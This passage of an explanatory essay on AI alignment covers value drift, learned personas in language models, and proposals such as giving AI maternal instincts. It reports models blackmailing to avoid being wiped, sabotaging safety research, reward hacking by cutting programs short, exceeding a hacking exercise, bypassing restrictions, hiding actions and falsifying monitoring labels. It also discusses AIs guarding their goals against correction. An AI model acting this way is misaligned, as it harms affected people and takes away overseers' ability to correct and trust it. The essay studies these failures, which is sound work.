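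The robot could instead score its plans by the preferences the old man had before it arrived. It would then have no reason to make him love television, but it would also ignore any later change in his preferences, even one he had good reasons for. If his knees got worse and he came to prefer reading, the robot might keep sending him out to weed. Scoring plans this way is almost the same as no longer updating the robot's goal.

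Scoring plans by what he would want after careful reflection seems to avoid this, since he could reject the taste for television and keep the one for reading. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the robot would need another learned model to predict them, and it could exploit that model's errors too. If it asked him to reflect out loud, it could influence his conclusions by choosing which facts and arguments to show him. According to Williams and colleagues, earlier work by Carroll and others leaves it unclear whether any approach proposed so far would prevent harmful influence without unrealistic assumptions.

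## What goes wrong if the goal is fixed while the AI's understanding keeps changing?

If engineers worry that the robot will exploit the old man's reactions, they could stop it from learning from them. Once the robot wanted the right thing, they would halt the one of Byrnes's two learning processes that updates its desires and leave the one that updates its beliefs running.

Byrnes doubts that this would make the robot much less capable. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he explains that planning ahead requires up-to-date beliefs but not new desires. Learned habits do depend on new desires, but engineers could probably keep those desires too weak to override the ones that matter.

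### When to stop

Engineers often stop training an ordinary machine learning system early, before it fits the noise in its data. That works when the pattern they want is simpler than the noise. Byrnes doubts that good desires are simpler than bad ones. Suppose the robot kills the roses and tells the old man they are fine. "Don't mislead him" and "don't get caught misleading him" both require a model of what he believes. The robot would probably learn the second first, because the man gets annoyed only when he finds out. The engineers would then freeze the wrong desire however early they stopped.

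Halting only some of the changes might work better. If engineers have already picked out "human flourishing" and made it the robot's goal, they could let its other desires keep changing but prevent this one from weakening and any other from becoming as strong.

Byrnes thinks human brains do something similar. In his theory, the circuit that detects when we are thinking of another person learns only when someone is present, but it still responds when nobody is. He imagines a button that hurts faceless aliens who talk by gurgling and are too far away ever to affect him. The thought of their suffering would still be unpleasant to him, because thinking about absent people never trained his concern away.

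In July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes withdrew part of the lesson he had drawn from this. Halting updates doesn't make anyone kind, and it also produces phobias, in which just thinking of a spider sets off a fear that no later experience corrects. He now thinks concern for the aliens depends mainly on a reward that responds to the right thing, here the belief that they are happy or suffering.

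### A corridor with an extra square

Even a well-chosen goal can lose its meaning as the AI learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature. The agent has learned classical physics, so it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Then it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to something missing from its world model.

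De Blanc treats a goal as a function U that gives a value to each state in the agent's old model of the world. When the agent adopts a new model, it needs a map φ that translates each new state into old ones:

value of a new state = U(φ(new state))

If φ spreads a new state over several old ones with different probabilities, the agent takes the average of their values.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

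De Blanc wrote a program that searches for a map under which each model can stand in for the other. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of a move there, and translates the answer back. The closer this comes to the new model's own prediction, the better the map. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best of ten runs gave this result:

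| Square in the five-square corridor | Matching square in the four-square corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half value to the middle one. Nothing in either model shows whether its designers would have wanted that.

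De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even a faster version would match states that behave alike, and people may care a great deal about the difference between them. For example, a letter from the old man's sister and a good forgery have much the same effect on him.

An agent could avoid this problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

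### Human flourishing after the implant

Suppose engineers make "human flourishing" the robot's goal, and some years later a company starts selling a brain implant that removes loneliness. The old man, who lives alone, is thinking of getting one.

To keep things simple, suppose that in all the robot's training data, people's contentment and the amount of company they had rose and fell together. The robot could then have learned a concept that depends mostly on either one. With both measured from 0 to 1, its concept might be:

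flourishing = 0.7 × contentment + 0.3 × company

A second robot might have learned the same formula with the weights swapped. If the old man's contentment and company are both at 0.5, both robots score his life at 0.5. After the implant, his contentment rises to 1, but he stops seeing his friends and his company falls to 0. The first robot scores this life at 0.7 and would give him the implant, while the second scores it at 0.3 and would keep it from him. Until the implant existed, the engineers could not have told the robots apart from their judgements of real lives.

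The robot also keeps learning. It might read new research and conclude that contentment is several separate processes, or that talking to a chatbot affects the brain much as a friend's visit does. The pattern that engineers marked as good would then respond to different things, even though nobody had changed the value they gave it. Byrnes compares this to building a motivation system on "shifting sand".

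He isn't sure what an AI would do when a plan fits its concept in some ways but not in others. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones that nobody had marked as good, and so become indifferent to people. In that case, a better understanding of the old man would lead the robot to stop caring about him.

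### Why people can ask themselves again

Suppose Tom is considering the same implant, and Ruth wonders whether it would be good for him. Her concept of flourishing is no more precise than the robot's. But she can picture him smiling alone in a silent house and notice that she feels uneasy. Then she can picture him without the implant, lonely every evening, and perhaps feel worse. In Byrnes's view, her innate drives react to each scene she imagines, so she can keep imagining scenes and noticing her reactions until she reaches a judgment.

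An AI that has only learned the concept of human flourishing can't extend it to new cases as we do. When someone asks us whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, we think about it from several angles and say yes if it seems good. Byrnes thinks people overlook the role our drives play in that judgement because "flourishing" is largely another word for "good", so the concept itself appears to extend easily to new cases. The AI has learned from our past judgements but lacks the drives that would produce our next one. Byrnes therefore expects it to make mistakes that would look blatant to us, and he expects the same problem with goals such as "helpfulness" and "following norms".

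The robot could try to rely on people's drives by asking them how they feel about the implant or by predicting how they would feel. But it could influence their answers, and a model that predicts those answers may handle the implant no better. Engineers might instead want the robot's goal to be what people would want if they knew more, but Byrnes doesn't know how to make such a complicated idea the single-minded goal of a brain-like AI.

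### Do live drives work as well as this suggests?

Beren Millidge replied to Byrnes that an AI might well think through a new case much as a person does. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions they picked up in training.

Another commenter guessed that if Byrnes reflected for a day, his moral judgements would be closer to those of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, than to most people's. The commenter hoped that with much longer reflection most people would end up closer to Byrnes than to Claude, because humans share most of their innate rewards, but gave this only a 70% chance.

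Byrnes answers that such cases are still too familiar. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a language model has seen many human judgements about strange futures. A real test would be a world as foreign to the model as ours would be to an ancient Egyptian. He also thinks today's models behave well mainly because they imitate human writing. He expects that reinforcement learning will become a larger part of training, and that a new kind of AI will eventually not use imitation at all. If he is wrong about that, Millidge's reply is much stronger.

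Millidge also thinks much of the morality that matters for alignment comes from culture and reasoning. Very few people before the 18th century had thought of anything like utilitarianism, which asks us to promote everyone's welfare, yet some people are now strongly drawn to it. He suggests that they learned the idea first, and enough exposure to it then changed what felt good or bad to them. An AI might acquire moral concern in the same way.

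Byrnes replies that every moral movement draws on something innate, such as compassion, spite or righteous anger. No movement campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. This is a good argument that human drives limit which causes people take up. But those drives have also shaped human writing, so the argument doesn't show that an AI trained on that writing needs drives of its own.

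Slavery is a harder case for Byrnes because the people who accepted it all had active innate drives. As Millidge points out, people lived alongside slaves for most of history and saw them suffer every day, yet almost nobody objected before the 18th century.

Byrnes agrees that people are often callous. He says he brings up human compassion only to show that a learning system can care about someone who will never reward or punish it. Another commenter thought at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button that hurts aliens, and Byrnes accepted that too.

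These answers defend Byrnes's claim that such concern is possible, but they weaken the claim that live drives keep a concept from drifting. A slaveholder who consulted his feelings would have had a fresh reaction, but often a terrible one. In Byrnes's theory, sympathy turns to pleasure when the sufferer seems like an enemy, and it fails if people look away. Live drives may still have one advantage over a frozen concept, because they gave abolitionists something in their opponents to appeal to.

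Millidge added that nobody knows how well people extend their morals to truly new conditions. An ancient Egyptian, for example, might be appalled that we don't worship Ra properly. Byrnes replied that he may have been thinking about this part of his argument "kinda wrong".

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith questions whether an AI has to apply concepts to new cases as people do. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those they trained on. This is reassuring when people can spot a mistake and recover from it, but less reassuring for a powerful AI that acts on one goal everywhere.

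Researchers also disagree about how much harm a badly extended concept would do. Some expect human extinction. Others expect an AI to go wrong gradually, or to bring about a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the gloomier view because he thinks many common ideas about what is good are too confused to survive better understanding, though he admits this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument".

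### Keep updating or stop?

In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes describes two related dilemmas, which he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma and the value drift dilemma.

| | If engineers allow change | If engineers stop change |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's reactions to what is good or bad** | Goodhart's law: new technology leads to situations where the training signal no longer matches what they intended | Ontological shifts: what the AI learned earlier stops meaning what it did |
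| **Values such as "torture is bad"** | Nobody can work out what the AI will want later | The AI can't improve morally, and its values may break as technology and understanding change |

Byrnes finds all four outcomes unacceptable. He kept rejecting one plan because of the outcomes in the left-hand column, then its replacement because of those in the right-hand column. He now regards the dilemmas as unavoidable, since humanity would face them even if nobody could build such an AI. He tentatively leans towards allowing change in both cases, mainly because people already live that way.

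Byrnes hopes to reduce the risk by first using the AI as an adviser that studies the dangers of more powerful AI and reports what it finds. Some of the upheaval from new technology would then come only after the AI had started working on the problem. But this would delay only part of the trouble, because thinking hard about philosophy can also overturn a mind's concepts. Losing faith in God may be a mild case. Byrnes quotes the cryptographer Wei Dai, who observed in 2012 that someone who stops believing still sees a world of people and ordinary matter. Someone who came to see only microscopic particles would have to rethink far more.

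A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting* suggested raising an AI like a child and teaching it before it becomes superintelligent. Byrnes doubts that such lessons would last if the AI's desires kept updating. A mouse that has learned to like a smell because cheese follows it will usually lose interest once the cheese stops coming. He also cites identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country.

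If the updates continue, the AI's values will depend mostly on its reward function and the world it ends up in. This makes Byrnes's preferred option risky by his own standards, because he thinks every reward function in the reinforcement learning literature has flaws that no upbringing could make up for.

### When an AI protects its own goals

Byrnes also hopes that the AI will look ahead and preserve the values important to it. An AI with goals for the distant future would judge any change to those goals by its current goals, like the agent that has a reason to keep wanting to cure cancer.

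An AI could protect its goals just by avoiding certain experiences. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to end up wanting cigarettes. Similarly, if the robot cares about the old man's comfort and expects that pressing the "thank you" button would make it want to do so again, it could avoid the button. An AI might also have options that people lack, such as changing its own learning rate or building a successor that would keep its goals.

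An AI that protects its goals from change helps people if those goals are already good, because it will guard them against bad training. If its goals are bad, it will avoid experiences that could correct them. Engineers may also find it hard to predict which goals the AI will lock in, since this can depend on the order in which it learned things, or even on its network's random starting values.

Another commenter argues that an AI may lose some good motives more easily than others. The commenter gives the example of someone whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. Disliking the smell gives them no reason to object to a mask that blocks it. Likewise, if the robot's honesty is only a discomfort it feels while misleading someone, it may not object to losing that discomfort. But a robot that wants the garden tidy for the next twenty years has a reason to resist any change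 that would make it stop caring about the garden. A robot with both motives might therefore protect its plans for the garden and let its honesty go.

Byrnes has argued that motives like honesty can also concern the future. An AI that took pride in being honest might notice that it was gradually becoming less honest, and object. He leaves open whether that pride would be strong enough to outweigh the AI's other goals.

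An AI also might not protect its goals at all, since people often welcome changes in theirs. The same commenter doubts that an AI far more intelligent than people would be as open to such changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a design that would stay free of the incentive to preserve its goals and didn't find one.

A reader of *Notes on technical alignment* proposed a compromise in which the AI predicts where a change to its values would eventually lead. It would reject changes that end in torture, but wouldn't defend every quirk it started with. The reader thinks this compromise needs a decent set of starting values and some willingness to defer to people. It also needs the AI's concept of torture to keep its meaning while everything else changes.

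### Carrying a concept into new conditions

Some researchers want to teach AI systems to revise a concept safely when the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this skill as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, gave a precedent from physics in episode 18 of AXRP (2022). Physicists once explained light as waves in an invisible substance called the ether. When they gave up the ether, they found a new framework and extended the old results to fit it, rather than discarding them all.

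Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, illustrate the difficulty with a story they call apocryphal. A team trained a computer to spot tanks hidden in forests, but had photographed the tanks on sunny days and the empty forests on overcast ones, so "tank" and "sunny day" fitted the training pictures equally well. Leask and colleagues want an AI to generate several such interpretations of its training data so that it doesn't settle on one without noticing the others.

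*Alignment can improve generalisation* describes a test of this idea in CoinRun, a simple video game. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same rewards. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, standard agents ran to the right and picked it up only if they happened to pass it. "Go to the right" is the simpler goal, so a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong one, as Byrnes fears it would with honesty. The researchers' algorithm, ACE, explores levels with the coin in new places but gets no information about rewards there.

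Exploring can show an agent that its two possible goals now require different actions, but not which goal its designers meant. The agent could ask them, or it could satisfy both goals by getting the coin and then going to the right. Similarly, the robot could look for ways to make the old man content that also bring him company. Satisfying every reading of the goal becomes harder as new technology creates more choices where each option is bad under some reading. An AI that refused all such options would do very little. Asking would also help the robot less than the CoinRun agent, because CoinRun's designers know they meant the coin, while people may disagree about whether a contented hermit with an implant is flourishing.

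Engineers could try to give the AI a goal precise enough to survive any change in its world model. Byrnes thinks this might be possible, but he doesn't know of such a goal that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. The goal would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, not only in today's world, because judging a new technology means judging the world it would create, where the natural categories may be different.

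People sometimes settle such questions by argument. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats an AI's ability to reason about them in human-like ways as an important part of alignment in its own right. In 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a case for eventually handing important decisions to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy, instead of locking in what people value now. Such an AI might discover a moral mistake as serious as slavery that nearly everyone alive today accepts, or it might reason its way to a conclusion people would find monstrous. People would then have to decide which had happened.

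## What do today's language models show?

Language models have no innate drives, so they have nothing like the discomfort Ruth feels when Tom is unhappy. Yet the leading models comfort grieving users, refuse to help with most frauds, and can reason about a moral dilemma much as a considerate person would. If this behaviour comes from what the models have learned about people, it is the best evidence so far on whether such learning can support goals that serve human interests.

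### A character learned from text

Many researchers think a language model behaves considerately because it is playing a considerate character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*.

A language model learning to predict human writing has to keep track of what the characters in a story want and believe. In one example, a Claude model with only this first stage of training completes a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David has been quietly pursuing the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model could presumably have written David as a kinder character just as well.

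Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects a character the model could already write and then refines its personality. In their view, people who use Claude are talking to something like a character in a novel.

Language models sometimes talk as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to reward such claims, but a human character might well make them.

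Lu and colleagues found a direction in language models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and it then behaved less like an assistant.

The account is harder to test than these examples suggest. Models make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the models' limited abilities, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. This explanation is plausible, but it can be used to dismiss many answers that don't seem human. They also warn that researchers may recognise concepts carried over from human writing more easily than other concepts,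 which would make the evidence from inside the models look stronger than it is.

### Can imitation carry values?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and had thought longer over what a median human would want under the same conditions, though he thinks the choice would be close. If he is right, a system can acquire a good deal of human morality without a human brain or childhood. He remains very worried about future models.

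Byrnes agrees that language models often behave as if they had something like Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he attributes this to imitation. Unlike a person, a language model needs no innate drive to copy others, because its prediction of what a person would write becomes its reply. It can therefore write what a kind person would write even if its training never rewarded anyone's happiness.

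Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not a person would have done it, so Byrnes expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also expects competition to favour AI agents that are more determined and readier to bend rules, because an agent that works alone among people trying to trick it can't be too obliging. Other pessimists call the models' good behaviour fake or brittle. Byrnes declines to judge that dispute because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

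Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that considerate behaviour reveals what a system would pursue if it had more power. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They still think such kindness is much more likely to arise among aliens than spontaneously in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems. A model can write as different people without sharing their wishes.

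But developers deliberately strengthen the considerate character during post-training. The disagreement is partly about how deeply this changes the model, and some experiments offer evidence on this.

### One bad habit and the rest of the character

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to coding. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

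Marks and colleagues explain this by the kind of character who would write such code. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a client's program is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so training on the code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. In a stranger case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

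If this explanation is right, training on the same flawed code should do less damage when the code doesn't reflect badly on its writer. Researchers confirmed this by changing the training examples so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The model still learns to write the code but doesn't become hostile in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

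Wang and colleagues found part of the mechanism inside GPT-4o. One feature of its internal activity, which they called the "toxic persona", became active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened this feature and less when they suppressed it. The hostile character was apparently already in the model, and training on the bad code made the model more likely to adopt it.

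Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but reinforcement learning can accidentally teach one to cheat. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole, as the garden robot would if it held down the man's thumb.

The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program stop early so that it seems to pass its tests. They then used reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training where such cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When helping with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary training from human feedback made it behave well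 in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

This gives some support to Byrnes's worry, since reinforcement learning with a flawed score spoiled an otherwise decent character. But the damage spread in the way Marks and colleagues would expect. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have generalised from cheating to the kind of character who cheats, so reinforcement learning didn't simply override imitation here.

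The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and taught the model about them beforehand. But it shows that good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how the same model will behave as an agent.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic had already seen this gap in its own models. In a fictional test scenario, a model had the goal of serving American interests and read emails showing that Kyle, who was about to wipe it, was having an affair. Models that blackmailed Kyle often reasoned that they couldn't serve their goal once they no longer existed.

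In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this misbehavior and also work in other situations. They suspected that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when it met an unfamiliar situation as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had some other name.

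Researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when it had the chance, and averaged the three rates. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
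| Similar situations, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone made surprisingly little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. To get examples that included reasoning, the researchers told the model to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed this instruction before training on what it had written.

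The advice examples are more interesting because the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. For instance, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting round a rule, and the AI helps them think it through. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it to fit principles set by Anthropic. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the advice.

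On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on situations like the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audit. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on such situations and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike these. Developers who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought they had solved the problem.

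These results complicate the comparison with people who know right from wrong but don't care. In the study by Tassy and colleagues, psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do but not what they judged acceptable. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on judgements about other people's dilemmas changed the model's own choices. Knowledge and conduct seem more closely connected in a language model than in some people, perhaps because one character produces both.

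The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In many of the stories, an AI stays calm in a difficult conversation while the narrator explains its reasons. None of the stories were about blackmail, but together with the documents they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This suggests that a model's idea of how an AI behaves comes partly from its training text.

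The improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but this doesn't answer Byrnes, because that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. A harder test would reward the model only for finishing difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But researchers could already measure all ten problems, which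 won't be true of every failure that matters.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is one of the three researchers behind the persona account, so this assessment comes from someone who thinks models have characters. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the obvious training failed to generalise and only some of the alternatives succeeded. Most of that paper's experiments used smaller or older Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence that the methods would keep working as models grew.

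### Values of its own, or obedience?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the principles behind this training and describes the character the company is aiming for. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and be good at its work, as a person can. When the company published the document in January, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways.

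The constitution discusses a simpler alternative, an AI that cares only about conforming to some outside authority. Such an AI might refuse to help make a biological weapon because its developer forbids it, without caring whether anyone dies. Anthropic's main objection is that if the AI stopped accepting that authority, it would have no other values to restrain it. The company also fears that training for obedience and indifference could affect the rest of a model's character, and the experiments with bad code make this plausible. Finally, Anthropic thinks a mind without values of its own would be less like a human one, so people would have less experience to draw on in understanding it.

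However, an AI with its own values may have the wrong ones and act on them. The constitution therefore asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even where its other values might conflict with this. Anthropic accepts that this middle course carries some of the risks of both extremes. Herd would put more weight on instructions, for much the same reason.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and, in one case, coached whistleblowers. Helping a whistleblower could come from real concern for other people, so training a model to care more might make this behaviour more common.

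Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also gave answers closer to it on open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less, which is good evidence that they had learned more than how to recite it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the document supplies a kind of character rare in fiction, such as an AI comfortable with people switching it off. After training on advice, a model in the blackmail test wrote that its shutdown was a legitimate company decision and that it should comply.

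### Agents on real systems

Some evidence about how models behave comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

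Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

The trouble extends beyond Anthropic's models. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The case studies on Anthropic's blog cover models from several developers and include falsified labels for monitoring AI.

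Models can do harm without having a secret plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's summer incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models, which showed motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. An ambitious employee may have the same faults without hating anyone. But a considerate character should restrain a model most when doing harm would help it succeed, and it failed to restrain the models in these cases.

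The model's beliefs also matter. In four earlier incidents, Claude broke into real systems after its testers told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it may not have known that it was harming anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model little chance to do comparable harm.

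### From behaviour to goals

Nearly all these results are about how models behave. They show that training on reasons can change a model's choices in situations it hasn't seen, and that the effects of bad training can also carry over to new situations. Neither finding shows what a model's final goals are, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. The robot's goal, for example, could be either the old man's comfort or the button press.

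Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of how a language model relates to the Assistant, the character it plays. Some people picture the model as a monster wearing a friendly mask, playing the Assistant to serve purposes of its own. Others compare the model to a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant as a program and has no purposes at all. If the second view is right, developers could make the system's intentions safe by giving the Assistant good ones. If the first is right, improving the Assistant might only hide the model's own purposes better. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the model's behavior the Assistant character explains, and whether further training will create goals outside that character.

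Evidence from inside the models is more useful than good behaviour alone. The toxic persona feature affects what GPT-4o does, and it comes from the model's knowledge of human characters. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's preferences changed with the character it was playing. Both findings suggest much of what looks like a goal belongs to the character the model is playing. They are harder to explain if a single hidden goal controls everything, but they don't rule one out. They also mean a model could lose its good goals by changing character.

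The Assistant may not be a single, settled character either. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, described their own beliefs differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think".

Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt is harder to test. A system that behaved well only because it was weak would pass the same tests as one that cared about people, and nobody can safely give a model overwhelming power to see what it does. The blackmail test is a partial substitute, since it gives a model some power over one person and a reason to use it, but a model might recognise that the test is fictional.

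Researchers can sometimes learn a model's reasons by reading the private reasoning it writes before it acts. Kutasov and colleagues switched this reasoning off and trained only the explanations that users see. Private reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team now works on detecting misaligned intentions from a model's internal activity, including intentions that never appear in its writing.

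## Would built-in social drives hold an AI's goals to human interests better?

Nobody can yet be sure what goals a well-behaved language model has, so some researchers would rather build concern for people into an AI than hope it learns it from human writing. Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known proposal of this kind in August 2025, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts".

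### A mother and her baby

Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining control, because both help it achieve almost any other goal. He wants such an agent to care about people as a mother cares about her baby, and doesn't think people should try to dominate it. The AI might be able to remove this maternal instinct, but Hinton says most of these AI mothers won't want to, "because they don't want us to die" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

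This is a good argument about a mother who cares about her baby's welfare. She would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her baby, because she can foresee the baby going hungry. But if she only disliked the sound of crying, she would have no reason to refuse the pill, or a pair of earplugs. A built-in reward therefore gives an AI a reason to protect its care for humans only if it produces a final goal that concerns their welfare. Hinton's "most" is also a weak guarantee if there are many such AIs and the rest can't restrain the few that drop the instinct.

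Hinton has kept returning to the idea. Asked in Toronto in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he said "Not really". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes what he said next: "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but not your mother, and that he raised the idea again on Canadian radio in February 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that his appearance at a New York summit that spring set off an argument with cognitive scientists. Balogh reports that he made the same proposal in his October talk, which TU Wien's *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) lists under the title "Is AI Like Us and Will It Like Us?"

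The remark about firing your mother is less comforting than it sounds, because a maternal instinct might keep people safe and well without leaving them in charge. A mother may arrange her whole day around her baby's cries, but she will still take scissors away from the baby. Hinton seems to accept this. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a September interview in which he said that people might be safer with an AI whose main concern was their well-being. He added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

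### Rules, chemistry and the work of caring

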